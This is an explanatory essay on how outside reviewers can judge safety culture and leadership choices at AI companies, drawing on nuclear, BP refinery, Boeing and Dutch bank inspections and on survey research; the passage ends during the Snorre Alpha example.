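# How outsiders can assess safety culture and leadership selection at AI companies

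## What is safety culture, and who can review it from outside?

Safety culture is the set of shared priorities and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives safety when it conflicts with speed, cost or ambition. The term comes from nuclear power, but people now also apply it to railways, hospitals, oil companies and frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These developers say safety guides their decisions. In September 2026, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document promising, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

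A promise like that is easy to make. To judge whether the company keeps it, an outsider has to find out what the company does when safety requires it to give something up. Much of the evidence is in whom the company hires, pays, promotes and puts in charge.

### Where the term came from

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. That August the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, held a review meeting on the accident. The agency's panel of senior experts, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), introduced the phrase "safety culture" in its summary report on the meeting. The phrase spread, but five years later the IAEA's director general conceded that it was still open to interpretation and that guidance on how to assess it was lacking.

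INSAG responded with *Safety Culture* (1991), which still provides the standard definition of safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that makes nuclear plant safety "an overriding priority", so that safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance". The glossary entry in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) gives the IAEA's 2016 version, which is almost the same but doesn't mention nuclear plants. Strictly, the definition describes a good safety culture, which an organisation either has or lacks, but in everyday use a company can also have a poor one. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Culture* (2017) gives the US transport department's plainer definition, "a commitment to safety over competing goals and demands". The competing goals are the important part, because a company with no deadline and no rivals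 would never have to show which goal it puts first.

INSAG knew that attitudes are hard to see and predicted that every manager would claim to have the right ones ("All will say: 'But this is what we do already'"). It therefore looked for tangible signs, and its 1991 report ends with pages of questions for judging a particular organisation. Several concern careers. Do annual appraisals have a section on attitude to safety? What standing does the senior safety manager have beside the heads of other functions? Can anyone name a case in which a candidate's attitude to safety helped to decide a promotion to management? INSAG wrote these questions for self-examination and warned against using them as a yes-or-no checklist. Outsiders can use them too, and have less reason than the company to recall only the favourable cases.

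The group also changed its mind about Chernobyl. Its first report had emphasized the role of the control room operators. After new Soviet studies came out, INSAG published a revision, *The Chernobyl accident* (1992). The IAEA says this shifted the emphasis towards the faulty design of the control rods and safety systems, and towards failings in how the Soviet industry managed and regulated safety. INSAG now wrote that deficient safety culture had run "throughout the Soviet design, operating and regulatory organizations", in a passage that also appears in *Much ado about safety culture* (2006). A reviewer who talks only to the staff nearest the hazard can therefore miss failings in design, management and regulation.

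### Culture and climate

Safety climate is what staff say about safety at one moment. Researchers usually study culture through observation and interviews, and climate through questionnaires (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2018). Climate also varies more over time. According to a review for the National Safety Council, an American non-profit, a snapshot of one organisation might look different depending on whether work was on schedule. The review also says that most studies of "safety culture" have really dealt with climate. A favourable staff survey published by an AI company is therefore evidence about its safety climate at the time of the survey.

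Climate still matters, because staff are good observers of what their employer wants. *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate* (Zohar and Luria, 2005) explains that workers face many rules, some of them contradictory, and have to work out which ones count by watching for patterns. If supervisors keep setting safety aside whenever production falls behind, workers conclude that speed is rewarded more than care, whatever the written policy. In the same researchers' earlier study of army field units, when safety and the mission conflicted, the share of supervisors' decisions that favoured safety predicted the unit's safety climate.

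Their 2005 results make it harder to judge a company by its top management. The organisation's climate affected how safely people behaved only through the climate in their own work group. Groups within the same organisation also differed meaningfully, because supervisors have discretion in how they apply the rules. An average score for an AI company could therefore hide differences between careful and careless teams.

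### What people say and what they do

The most widely used map of organisational culture comes from Edgar Schein, a psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Schein (1990), in *Organizational Culture*, distinguished three levels:

- **Artefacts** are what a visitor can see or read: the office, the way people address each other, company records, published statements of philosophy.
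- **Stated values** are the reasons people give for what they do.
- **Underlying assumptions** are beliefs so familiar that members no longer notice or discuss them.

At an AI company, a published safety policy is an artefact, and an executive's explanation of it is a stated value. An assumption might be something nobody would write down, such as the belief that the company can't let a competitor release a model first.

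Outsiders mostly get artefacts. Schein warned in *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1984) that such data are "easy to obtain but hard to interpret". To reach the assumptions, a reviewer looks for places where the levels conflict. For example, Schein's *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture* (2014) describes American companies that praise teamwork but base every reward on individual performance. Asking why reveals the assumption that only individuals can really be held to account.

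He also describes a colleague's method for finding out why workers break safety rules. The colleague asks a group of workers which rules are important, whether it is ever OK to break one of them, and why it is OK in that situation. In New York, for example, electricity workers had taken off their safety glasses in manholes on a hot day because the glasses steamed up and they could not see. The method depends on insiders who are willing to talk, and an unwelcome reviewer may not have any.

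Chris Argyris and Donald Schön described a similar gap after a colleague asked them in 1971 to help prepare school administrators to carry out reforms. They came to think that people struggle to learn new ways of acting because older, unspoken ones already govern what they do. In their 1974 preface, which Gall quotes, they call these "theories-in-use" and distinguish them from the "espoused theories" that people use to describe and justify their behaviour. The equivalents for a company are its stated values, meaning what it says it puts first, and its values in use, meaning what its decisions show it puts first.

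*Teaching Smart People How to Learn* (Argyris, 1991) describes a team of management consultants who said they believed in continuous improvement. At a recorded meeting about a disappointing project, their manager spent some three hours going through his own mistakes, then asked the team about theirs. They blamed the clients and their managers. Argyris did not think they were lying. He argued that people are usually unaware of the gap between what they say they do and what they actually do, and that an interview or questionnaire will only collect their own account. An AI executive who says that safety comes first may therefore be sincere and still be wrong about the company. The evidence for this well-known theory is narrow, however, because Argyris and his associates did the vast majority of the research on their models themselves, according to the online essay *Chris Argyris*.

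Cooper (2016), in *Navigating The Safety Culture Construct*, reviewed three decades of literature and found so many competing definitions that they confuse both academics and industry. Schein doubted that a large organisation has a single safety culture and expected at least three subcultures: executives who watch the finances, engineers who want to design human error out of the system, and operators who deal with whatever goes wrong. He also thought that young organisations, and those that keep losing key executives, have weak cultures because their members have not been through enough together. Some AI companies are only a few years old, so a reviewer may find that their habits have not settled yet.

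### Why promotions are telling evidence

A company gives up almost nothing by issuing a mission statement, whereas a promotion uses up a scarce post and disappoints anyone else who wanted it. The person promoted then appraises other staff, chooses new hires and has a say in the next hard decision, so the promotion keeps affecting the company in a way that a statement does not.

Schein made much the same distinction in his account of how leaders embed a culture. His primary means include what leaders measure, how they react in a crisis, and the criteria they actually use to reward, recruit, promote and remove people. His secondary means include formal creeds and charters, office design and company legends. The two kinds can conflict. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work on health and safety at work, describes organisations that declare safety a key value and then "construct measures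 and reward structures that promote the opposite".

In a hypothetical case, an AI company plans to release a model in early March. A tester on the safety team objects that nobody has finished checking whether the model can help a novice break into computer networks. The product lead argues for releasing on time and fixing problems later. The company delays for three weeks, and a competitor releases its own model first. So far the company looks good, because it accepted a competitive setback for the sake of caution. At the next review, it has one senior post to fill, and the tester and the product lead both want it.

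If the tester gets the job, staff learn that raising an objection that led to an expensive delay did not harm the tester's career, and someone with a record of raising objections now helps decide on releases. If the product lead gets it, the delay starts to look like a mistake the company does not want to repeat. That choice may have an innocent explanation, such as the product lead being the better manager or the tester's worry proving groundless. Colleagues will still draw their own conclusions, and the next person with doubts about a launch will act on what they believe happened.

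A single case proves little. Zohar and Luria argue that workers can infer priorities only from a pattern of practices, and the same applies to outsiders. They also argue that a supervisor's everyday praise and criticism shape behaviour more than appraisals, pay rises and transfers, which come late and are uncertain. For an outsider, though, promotions have the advantage of leaving a record, unlike a manager's informal reactions.

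### How a frontier AI developer is organised

Titles and reporting lines differ between companies and change often, but the basic structure is similar. A board of directors oversees the company and appoints or dismisses the chief executive. Google DeepMind is an exception because it is part of Alphabet, whose board also oversees a search and advertising business. The chief executive sets budgets, picks department heads and usually makes the final decision on major releases.

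Below that level, research teams design and train the models, and product teams turn them into paid services. "Safety team" can mean several groups. Some study how to make models follow human intentions, some test for dangerous abilities, and others build the safeguards that block misuse or protect the company's systems from theft. These groups may report to the head of research, to a separate safety chief or to the product side. The reporting line matters to a reviewer because it determines who appraises the safety staff. How the company divides its computing power also matters, because research, products and safety work all need it and there is never enough.

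A release decision brings these groups together. Once researchers have trained a model, testers give it questions and scenarios and analyse its responses. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the process to NPR as a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again before the developer decides whether to release. Safety staff report what they found, product staff have a target date, and an executive or a small committee decides. The company then often publishes a "system card", a report on the model that mentions test results, sometimes with little detail about how testers reached them. A reviewer of safety culture wants to know who objected, whether that person could stop the release or only advise against it, and what happened to them afterwards, but system cards seldom include this.

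### Who the outside reviewers are

An outside reviewer is anyone not under the company's control who judges its practices. Reviewers differ most in what they can insist on seeing.

| Reviewer | Can demand | Can only request |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Whatever its legal powers cover, such as reports, documents or testimony | Anything beyond those powers |
| Court | Documents and sworn testimony that bear on a case before it | Very little, since it does not go looking for problems without a case |
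| Auditor | Records that the law or its contract entitles it to see; it can also refuse to sign off | Everything else |
| Evaluator | What its agreement with the company promises | More time, unreleased models, interviews with staff |
| Rating group | Nothing | Answers to its questions; otherwise it scores public documents |
| Journalist | Nothing from the company, though public-records laws may open government files | Interviews, comments and documents, including from former staff |

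Legal powers vary considerably between countries. Some banking regulators, for instance, can apply a fit and proper test, a check on whether a person is suitable for a senior post.

Most specialist reviewers of AI companies are evaluators, and they work largely at the companies' invitation. NPR found no law in force that requires developers to give them access. The European Union's AI Act only recommends outside evaluation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

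OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with the Astra model before release. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its work to fit and in the end got four. The time a company gives its reviewers is a small piece of evidence about its priorities, since every extra day can delay a launch.

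It is also hard to find independent reviewers. METR, a prominent evaluation non-profit, takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. But it has disclosed that free use of their models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at these companies. In September 2026, Anthropic agreed to embed evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture and give them employee-like access, but Accenture also has a business arrangement with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's products. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard and has worked in nuclear safety, thinks some overlap is unavoidable because people with enough expertise to judge these companies will probably have had contact with them before.

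Evaluators also focus mainly on subjects other than safety culture. The work NPR describes covers what models can do, how they misbehave and whether a company's safety protocols are sound. Information about whom the company promoted after a delayed launch would be in its personnel files. A regulator or a court with the right powers may be able to order the company to open those files, but everyone else has to ask the company or find someone who was there.

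## How do inspectors in other industries examine safety culture?

Inspectors in nuclear power, oil, aviation and banking have examined organisational culture for years, and many of them have published their methods. As Schein described, what a visitor can easily see is hard to interpret, so inspectors in all these industries triangulate, which means they compare several independent kinds of evidence on the same question. For example, a reviewer who talked only to managers who believe that safety comes first would be reassured, even if the company's operators disagreed and its bonus scheme rewarded only output.

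These inspectors got through the door in very different ways, and that affected what they could find out.

### Nuclear power

The IAEA sends teams to carry out what it calls an Independent Safety Culture Assessment (ISCA). Under the IAEA's *OSART Independent Safety Culture Assessment (ISCA) Guidelines* (2016), this belongs to OSART, the agency's programme of safety reviews at working nuclear plants. The agency chooses the reviewers, but it cannot force an inspection on anyone and comes only when a country invites it. According to the IAEA's *ISCA review mission*, the team uses five methods, each of which makes up for a weakness in the others:

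- Document review shows how managers intend the plant to run.
- A questionnaire reaches many people, but only on the subjects its author thought of.
- Interviews let people explain their answers and raise other subjects.
- Focus groups, which are discussions with several staff at once, show what people will say in front of colleagues.
- Observation shows what people do when they have work to finish.

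The team combines the results into an "image" of the organisation's culture, then compares it with the agency's safety standards and its list of the characteristics of a good safety culture. This order makes sense because a team that started with the list would tend to look only for what was on it. The team discusses its findings with senior managers throughout the visit and delivers a detailed report soon afterwards, and the agency schedules a follow-up. World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture* describes a newer model that will supply further criteria for these assessments. The IAEA wrote the model for use at other facilities as well as nuclear power plants.

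The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the country's reactors, so it can inspect them without an invitation. When a plant's performance has badly deteriorated, the NRC uses inspection procedure 95003 to help decide whether the plant should keep running. By then, the operator has usually hired a third party to assess the plant's safety culture. Nobody on that team may be an employee of the plant or of the utility that runs it. Under the 2022 version of the procedure, NRC inspectors evaluate the third party's work and then carry out their own "graded" assessment, meaning they fit its depth to the case.

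The operator therefore picks the first reviewers, and the regulator checks their work. Under NRC guidance, inspectors check whether the assessment's scope and method match what the agency asked for, and they read the operator's response. They then interview staff and hold focus groups to learn what people at the site think without relying on a consultant's summary.

When the NRC does its own assessment, it tells inspectors to look for consistent patterns in attitudes and behaviour. They ask staff about norms, the unwritten rules of "how we do things around here", which may differ from written policy. They combine interviews with documents, structured observation and case studies. In a case study, an inspector can follow one past problem from the first report to the final decision, which makes it hard for anyone to answer with general statements of principle. The NRC certifies its safety culture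 assessors after private study, courses and on-the-job training.

The NRC's *Independent Safety Culture Assessment Followup* (2025) also has inspectors return to check whether the operator recognises the weaknesses that contributed to its problems and whether its corrective actions are good enough. The drawback is that the process starts only when a plant is already in trouble. An NRC review team has recommended letting the agency evaluate safety culture at plants with milder problems if the circumstances warrant it. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation has given its specialist inspectors a similar set of methods for targeted assessments, which Shaw describes in a conference paper.

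### Oil: the Baker Panel on BP

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency, urged BP to commission an independent panel on its safety culture. BP commissioned one that October, chaired by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. Reliable Plant reports that BP's chief executive, John Browne, appointed the panel, and the CSB states that BP funded it.

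The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) produced a severe report on BP, even though BP had chosen and paid the panel's members. The eleven members included a union official who monitored refinery safety, a professor of system safety and a former board member of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB). The report also described the panel's methods in unusual detail.

It focused on process safety (preventing leaks, fires and explosions) rather than personal safety (preventing accidents such as slips and falls, which usually hurt one worker at a time).

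#### What BP let the panel see

The panel had no power to subpoena documents or put anyone under oath, but BP handed over most of what the panel requested, and the panel and its staff reviewed more than 340,000 pages. BP refused to produce documents about specific individuals, including performance contracts, appraisals and disciplinary records, although it supplied some examples and described others orally. It also withheld legally privileged documents, and nobody ran a general search of its email. The panel believed that BP had acted in good faith, but the personnel records BP withheld would best show whether a careful manager does well at the company.

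The panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people. At the four unionised refineries, staff picked hourly workers from lists that BP and the union had drawn up together. At the fifth, Cherry Point in Washington state, BP drew up the list alone. Nobody from BP or the union sat in on these interviews, and nobody made a transcript. The interviewers promised not to tell BP what a worker said and offered anonymity, but they said they could not guarantee confidentiality.

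By contrast, a BP lawyer attended the interviews with corporate managers and with each refinery's senior leaders, and any other manager could ask for one to attend. The panel was satisfied that people had been candid, but managers have good reason to be careful when their employer's lawyer is in the room.

#### The survey

In May 2006 the panel invited everyone who worked at the five refineries to take a survey. It had found no suitable questionnaire on process safety, so it wrote its own, with 65 statements to agree or disagree with. An outside research firm ran the survey on paper and online. Of 10,298 employees and contractors, 7,451 (72%) took part, and the response rate was at least 65% at every refinery. A high response rate matters because the people who skip a survey may be the most frightened or the most cynical.

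A questionnaire without names can still reveal who gave which answers. If a site has four maintenance managers and the published results show that three of them distrust the leadership, their boss can make a good guess at who they are. The panel therefore promised not to produce results for any group of fewer than 15 people. As a result, it could publish nothing on maintenance managers at the Toledo refinery, for example, and it mostly left out three whole job groups because they were too small at some sites.

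The same rule would cause trouble at an AI company, where a safety team might have fewer than 15 members. A reviewer could merge several teams, but that would hide the kind of differences between work groups that Zohar and Luria found. Or the reviewer could leave small teams out of the survey results and learn about them from interviews.

The panel had no results from other companies or earlier years, so it could not tell whether BP was worse than its competitors or was improving. Instead, it compared BP's refineries and job groups with one another. The panel thought that the risk of a catastrophe called for a stricter standard than that of an ordinary staff survey, where 60% favourable answers might be respectable. It generally treated a result as deserving more attention when the share of negative answers approached 20%, and particular attention from management when it exceeded 25%, though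 it acknowledged that no definitive threshold exists.

One statement was that refinery managers gave process safety a high priority "through actions and not just empty slogans". The table shows what share of each of two groups disagreed or tended to disagree.

| Refinery | Operators | Operations managers |
|---|---|---|
| Carson | 17% | 0% |
| Cherry Point | 12% | 5% |
| Texas City | 29% | 6% |
| Toledo | 54% | 12% |
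| Whiting | 16% | 4% |

Managers described process safety more favourably than operators did at every refinery, and the gap was very large at Toledo. Senior managers there typically told interviewers that production did not override process safety, but many lower and middle managers were sceptical, and hourly workers widely believed that production came first. A consulting firm had reported in June 2004, before the Texas City explosion, that Toledo's culture put production ahead of safety.

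Interviews can also help explain odd survey results. At Cherry Point, only 5% of maintenance technicians disagreed with the statement about management's priorities, yet 41% agreed that process safety was secondary to production in their own work group. Both results could be accurate, but some technicians may have misread a statement, because agreement was the favourable answer to one and the unfavourable answer to the other. Few people interviewed there thought that production overrode process safety, which makes a misreading more likely.

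Timing can also mislead a reviewer. At Texas City, the panel's staff interviewed hourly workers in early 2006, while the refinery was shut after a hurricane. They interviewed managers about four months later, during a careful restart that had impressed many people. Managers were more optimistic about the culture than the workers were, but the timing of the interviews may explain part of the difference.

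#### Checking the equipment

The panel also wanted to know whether BP's safety procedures were merely "paper systems". It sent independent engineers to four of the refineries for two weeks each to examine a sample of equipment and records. It agreed to BP's request to rely on another firm's audit for Texas City, provided its own consultants could observe and do extra work.

At the Whiting refinery in Indiana, the engineers found unwanted pressure between a tower's relief valves and the discs beneath them, which are designed to burst in an emergency. They then read two years of quarterly logs, and every log recorded higher pressure than intended at seven of the eight discs. The problem had persisted even though operators kept recording it, so a reviewer who checked only that the refinery kept logs would have missed it.

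#### Leadership and bonuses

The panel concluded that BP's leaders had not made process safety a core value. Only one of BP's 18 "group values" covered health and safety, and none of its four "brand values" did. Its leaders had also taken declining injury rates as a sign that the refineries were safe, although a low rate of slips and falls is weak evidence that an explosion is unlikely. Browne was famous for speaking about climate change, and the panel thought that comparable leadership on process safety would probably have improved the refineries' performance.

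BP managers' bonuses reflected the same priorities. They depended mainly on annual performance contracts, and before 2006 nothing in these contracts gave refinery managers a significant incentive to improve process safety. The only safety measures in the refineries' business plans were injury rates.

The panel also asked who had been penalized for the explosion. Browne's bonus for 2005 was 40% lower than the year before, although BP had just had its best financial year ever, and the panel inferred that the accident was part of the reason. Bonuses for senior executives in refining and marketing averaged 13% less than those of their peers elsewhere in BP. The six people BP dismissed were all hourly workers or low-level supervisors. The panel could not conclude from what BP had disclosed that the company had truly held its refining management accountable.

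#### Afterwards

BP agreed to adopt all the panel's recommendations, including an independent monitor for five years, The Independent reported. The company had already begun to put better measures of process safety into performance contracts and bonus schemes. The wider industry took up the method more slowly. *The impact of the BP baker report* surveyed 384 subscribers to a process safety mailing list two years after the panel's report was published. Respondents knew the report and thought its findings applied beyond BP, but indicated that few organisations had used the panel's questionnaire, which anyone could obtain.

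After an accident, someone other than the company can choose the reviewers. When the Martinez refinery in California had an accident, an oversight committee commissioned the safety culture assessment and chose Scott Berger and Associates to do it.

### Aviation: the expert panel on Boeing

After two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, Congress passed a law in 2020 that required an expert review of the company's safety culture. The law specified the kinds of people the panel had to include, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) picked them. The 24 members included NASA specialists, academics, airline safety managers and representatives of the unions whose members design and assemble Boeing's aircraft. The panel's lawyer could not have worked for Boeing in the previous ten years. However, one member managed the FAA office that oversees Boeing, although the panel also criticized the FAA.

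The members began work in March 2023 and reported in February 2024, in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. They used three kinds of evidence:

- more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, including over 100 policies and procedures
- seven existing surveys by Boeing and two unions
- more than 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, with people from Boeing and the FAA

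The Boeing interviews covered six sites and every level from line workers to a member of the board.

Although Congress had ordered the review, the panel relied heavily on Boeing. All requests went through two Boeing contacts, and the company arranged the logistics of the interviews. Some interviewees mentioned that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. Members also had to sign non-disclosure agreements with Boeing and the FAA, which prevented them from using assistants to go through the documents. The agreements also prevented them from publishing proprietary information, so readers cannot check the findings against the evidence.

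Using existing surveys saved the Boeing panel time, and staff may answer a union more frankly than they answer their employer. A union may also have its own dispute with management, so it helps to have both union and employer surveys. But the panel published no response rates or percentages from these surveys, and it did not explain how it chose interviewees or protected small groups. The Baker Panel published much more on all these points. The Boeing panel recommended that the company bring in outside professionals to assess its safety culture regularly.

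#### The gap between managers and other staff

The panel observed a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and the rest of the organisation on safety culture. Boeing's changes since the crashes included a board safety committee, a chief aerospace safety officer and compulsory training. But many employees did not know about its safety culture programme or understand its purpose, and people in every discipline doubted that the new initiatives would last. Boeing could report how many people had completed the training, but it did not measure whether they had learned anything.

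The company had also set up a confidential reporting channel called Speak Up. Employees doubted that it was anonymous, found the various reporting channels confusing, and preferred to raise concerns with their own manager. This was a problem because managers who decided on pay, promotion and discipline might also investigate safety reports from within their own chain of command.

Retaliation was a particular worry for the 1,000 or so employees who approve designs and inspect parts on the FAA's behalf. They have to act independently of Boeing even though it pays them. Boeing had reorganised their management to protect them, and the panel thought this was an improvement. But the panel still saw room for retaliation, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide who goes on furlough. Some engineers in this group had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported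 to the old ones, which an organisation chart would not have shown.

When Boeing did not supply measurements of whether its reforms were working, the panel concluded that the company was not actively monitoring them. This is a reasonable inference about a company that has had years to collect the data, but reviewers should tell the company in advance that they will interpret missing data this way.

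Some of the most useful evidence was public. The panel calculated from Boeing's 2023 statement to shareholders that product safety had accounted for only about 4% of the annual bonus award for 2022, and anyone outside Boeing could have done the same. Executives also had a long-term incentive scheme, which required them to complete safety training.

The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations, and gave Boeing six months to produce an action plan. In September 2024, the FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). It said that it and Boeing were addressing them and that it was tracking the completion of each one. This tracking will show whether Boeing has rewritten a procedure, but someone would have to ask staff again to learn whether they now trust Speak Up.

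### Banking: watching the board

De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, supervises the country's financial institutions. DNB's *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture* explains that the 2008 financial crisis convinced it to look at "the people who pull the strings" as well as the figures. It set up a department for this in November 2010, which Nuijts, writing as its head, describes in *The next step*. VoxEU calls DNB the first supervisor in the world to treat culture and behaviour as risk factors. DNB wants to prevent reckless lending or misconduct, but it has the same problem as a safety inspector, because a bank can look healthy on paper while its leaders are making bad decisions.

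DNB uses its own staff and decides which institutions to examine. According to its *Moving from reflex to reflection*, it usually already has a specific concern, so its findings do not describe the average bank. As the supervisor, it can demand information and impose sanctions, but in this work it relies mainly on persuasion.

Its teams include psychologists, who sit in on board meetings and watch how the directors reach a decision. They look at, for example, whether anyone challenges a dominant chief executive or whether people fall silent once that person has spoken. They can then compare what they saw with what directors told them in interviews and with the minutes, which usually record the decision but not that people fell silent.

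Directors may behave better than usual because they know a psychologist is in the room. A chairman can be more polite during one meeting, but directors who have deferred to one another for years would probably struggle to fake a convincing disagreement. Observation also works for groups that are too small to survey. A board may have only ten members, so a rule against reporting on groups of fewer than 15 would rule out a survey, and a promise of anonymity would mean little to so few people anyway.

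The method takes a lot of skilled labour. FINSIA, an Australian professional body for finance, reported that a team of 13 experts had carried out about 100 assessments over eight years. Other regulators have used methods that take less labour. Global Relay's *How bank supervisors can better address behavior and culture* contrasts DNB's visits with the industry-wide surveys of Britain's Financial Services Culture Board and the self-assessments that Australia's banking regulator has required. Surveys and self-assessments cover more institutions, but they don't include observing decisions as they are made.

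The public sees mainly DNB's summaries of patterns across many banks, so outsiders cannot judge a particular examination. After more than a decade of this work, DNB (2023) concluded that much had improved at banks, but that executives and board members should spend more time reflecting on how they work. This is not an independent assessment, because DNB runs the programme. FINSIA reported that Wijnand Nuijts, who led the work, admitted that it was no panacea.

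### A sequence for reviewers

Inspections in the four industries share most of the sequence below, although none described here completed every step. As an example, suppose a reviewer at an AI company wants to know whether staff suffer for objecting to a model's release.

1. Agree the terms in writing. They should cover who appoints and pays the reviewers, what the company may refuse and who may sit in on interviews. The reviewers should keep the right to publish a list of refusals, as the Baker Panel did.

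2. Read before talking to anyone. Collect the release policy, earlier staff surveys, minutes and bonus rules, and write down what should be true if the company means what it says. If staff really can object without penalty, for instance, some past objectors should since have won promotion.

3. Survey everyone if possible. Use some of the same questions as earlier surveys, so that there is something to compare with. Fix the minimum group size before collecting any answers and publish the response rate. Break the results down by level and team, because a company-wide average can hide a group like Toledo's operators.

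4. Choose the interviewees from a full staff list, including contractors. Talk to junior staff without a manager or company lawyer present. Put the same questions to managers in the same few weeks, and ask both groups for a specific case.

5. Watch a real decision, such as a meeting on whether a model is ready for release. Note who raises doubts and what the others do next, then compare this with the minutes.

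6. Follow one or two past objections from beginning to end. Find the first message, the reply, the decision and what happened to the person's job afterwards. The records for that last part are the ones BP would not hand over, so the reviewer may need the objector's consent to see them.

7. Lay out the evidence question by question, and only then compare it with a standard. Agreement between sources counts for more when they are independent. A survey and a set of interviews may both pick up the same office rumour, whereas a pay record or a log comes from somewhere else. Where sources disagree, go back and find out why, as with the technicians at Cherry Point.

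8. Let the company correct errors of fact but not change the conclusions. Publish the report, and return after a set period to put the same questions to staff again. The company's own list of completed actions is not enough, since at Boeing some engineers had new supervisors on paper and went on reporting to the old ones.

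## How well do safety culture assessments predict accidents?

An inspection of this kind takes months of skilled work, so it matters whether companies that do well in one go on to have fewer accidents. They do have fewer ordinary workplace injuries, but the link is weak. Disasters are so rare that researchers have had too few cases to test the link properly. Nearly all the statistical evidence comes from staff surveys, which measure safety climate and are only one part of a full assessment.

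### Surveys and injuries

Researchers usually report the link between survey scores and injuries as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. Zero means the two are unrelated, and a negative number means that workplaces with better scores have fewer injuries. *Workplace Safety*, a meta-analysis by Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009), pooled research on what makes people work safely and found that the climate shared by a work group had the strongest association with accidents and injuries. The average correlation was −0.39 across six studies, according to Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*.

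That doesn't mean the surveys could have predicted the injuries, because researchers have often counted injuries from before the survey. Someone who has just seen a colleague break an arm will probably give the employer a worse rating, so the injury may explain the score. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) therefore analysed studies that counted injuries after the survey separately from those that counted earlier ones. The correlation between a group's survey scores and its injuries was −0.24 when the survey came first and −0.29 when the injuries came first.

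Sharon Clarke's 2006 meta-analysis had found the opposite. The correlation was stronger when surveys came before the accidents (−0.33 or −0.35, depending on which later paper quotes it) than when they came afterwards (−0.22). Beus and colleagues had only 11 results for surveys before accidents and 10 for surveys after, and the margins of error overlap, so it is still unclear which correlation is stronger.

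A correlation of −0.24 does not help much in judging a single company. Suppose a reviewer splits 200 companies into a better and a worse half by survey score, then splits them again a year later by injury rate. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 58 of the 100 companies with worse survey scores will be in the worse half for injuries, as will about 42 of the 100 with better scores. The correlation also varies a lot between workplaces. Beus and colleagues estimated that 95% of the true correlations would lie between −0.65 and 0.18, so at some workplaces a good score might precede slightly more injuries.

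Surveys also go out of date. The longer researchers counted injuries after a survey, the less well the survey predicted them, and the length of the count explained 39% of the variation between results. Last year's survey may be unreliable if an AI company has since reorganised its safety teams.

Injury counts can also be misleading. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that employees fail to report up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses, for reasons such as fear of discipline or of losing a bonus. A company whose staff are afraid to report injuries may therefore record fewer of them than a company with a better safety climate.

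*How is safety climate formed* (He, 2019) calls safety climate a "robust predictor of safety outcomes", citing Beus and colleagues among others. The link is robust in the sense that studies keep finding it, but it is not strong. Researchers also still disagree about what surveys should ask. *Determinants of Safety Climate in Industrial Settings* (da Silva, Bornia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed survey instruments and found no consensus on the core dimensions of safety climate. According to Beus and colleagues, the most useful dimension for predicting injuries is whether staff think management is committed to safety.

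### Surveys and nuclear plant performance

Morrow and colleagues tested whether a survey can predict how safely an organisation runs hazardous technology, which is closer to the worry about AI companies. In the summer of 2010, about 100 randomly chosen people at each US nuclear site received a survey, and 48% responded, giving 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites. The researchers compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in the same year and the next. Two of them worked for the NRC, and the third worked for the industry's own safety body, which owned the survey data.

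The table gives the correlations for six of the measures. An asterisk marks a statistically significant correlation, meaning that chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.

| Measure | Same year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Allegations made to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Rate of events due to human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
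| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Worker accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Of the 22 correlations with the overall score, 13 were significant, when chance alone would produce about one. But some of the measures also reflect staff opinion. An employee who distrusts the managers may both give a low score and complain to the NRC. The emergency shutdowns and chemical readings are harder to explain this way, so they are better evidence that the survey detected something about the plant.

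The study can't show that culture caused the differences. Old equipment and a tight budget, for example, might make staff unhappy and also cause frequent shutdowns. Morrow and colleagues also point out that there is no established threshold for a healthy score. A reviewer can use such a survey to decide which plant to look at first, but not to certify that a plant is safe.

### Good scores before bad accidents

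A 2003 survey gave a favourable picture of safety culture on Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform. On 28 November 2004, workers pulling tubing out of a damaged well accidentally sucked up gas, which escaped through the seabed beneath the platform. Lindberg's *Blowout on Snorre A* describes how 35 people stayed on board, restarted the generators despite the risk of igniting the gas, and pumped heavy mud into the well until they had it under control. The Norwegian regulator said that only chance and favourable circumstances had prevented a major accident.

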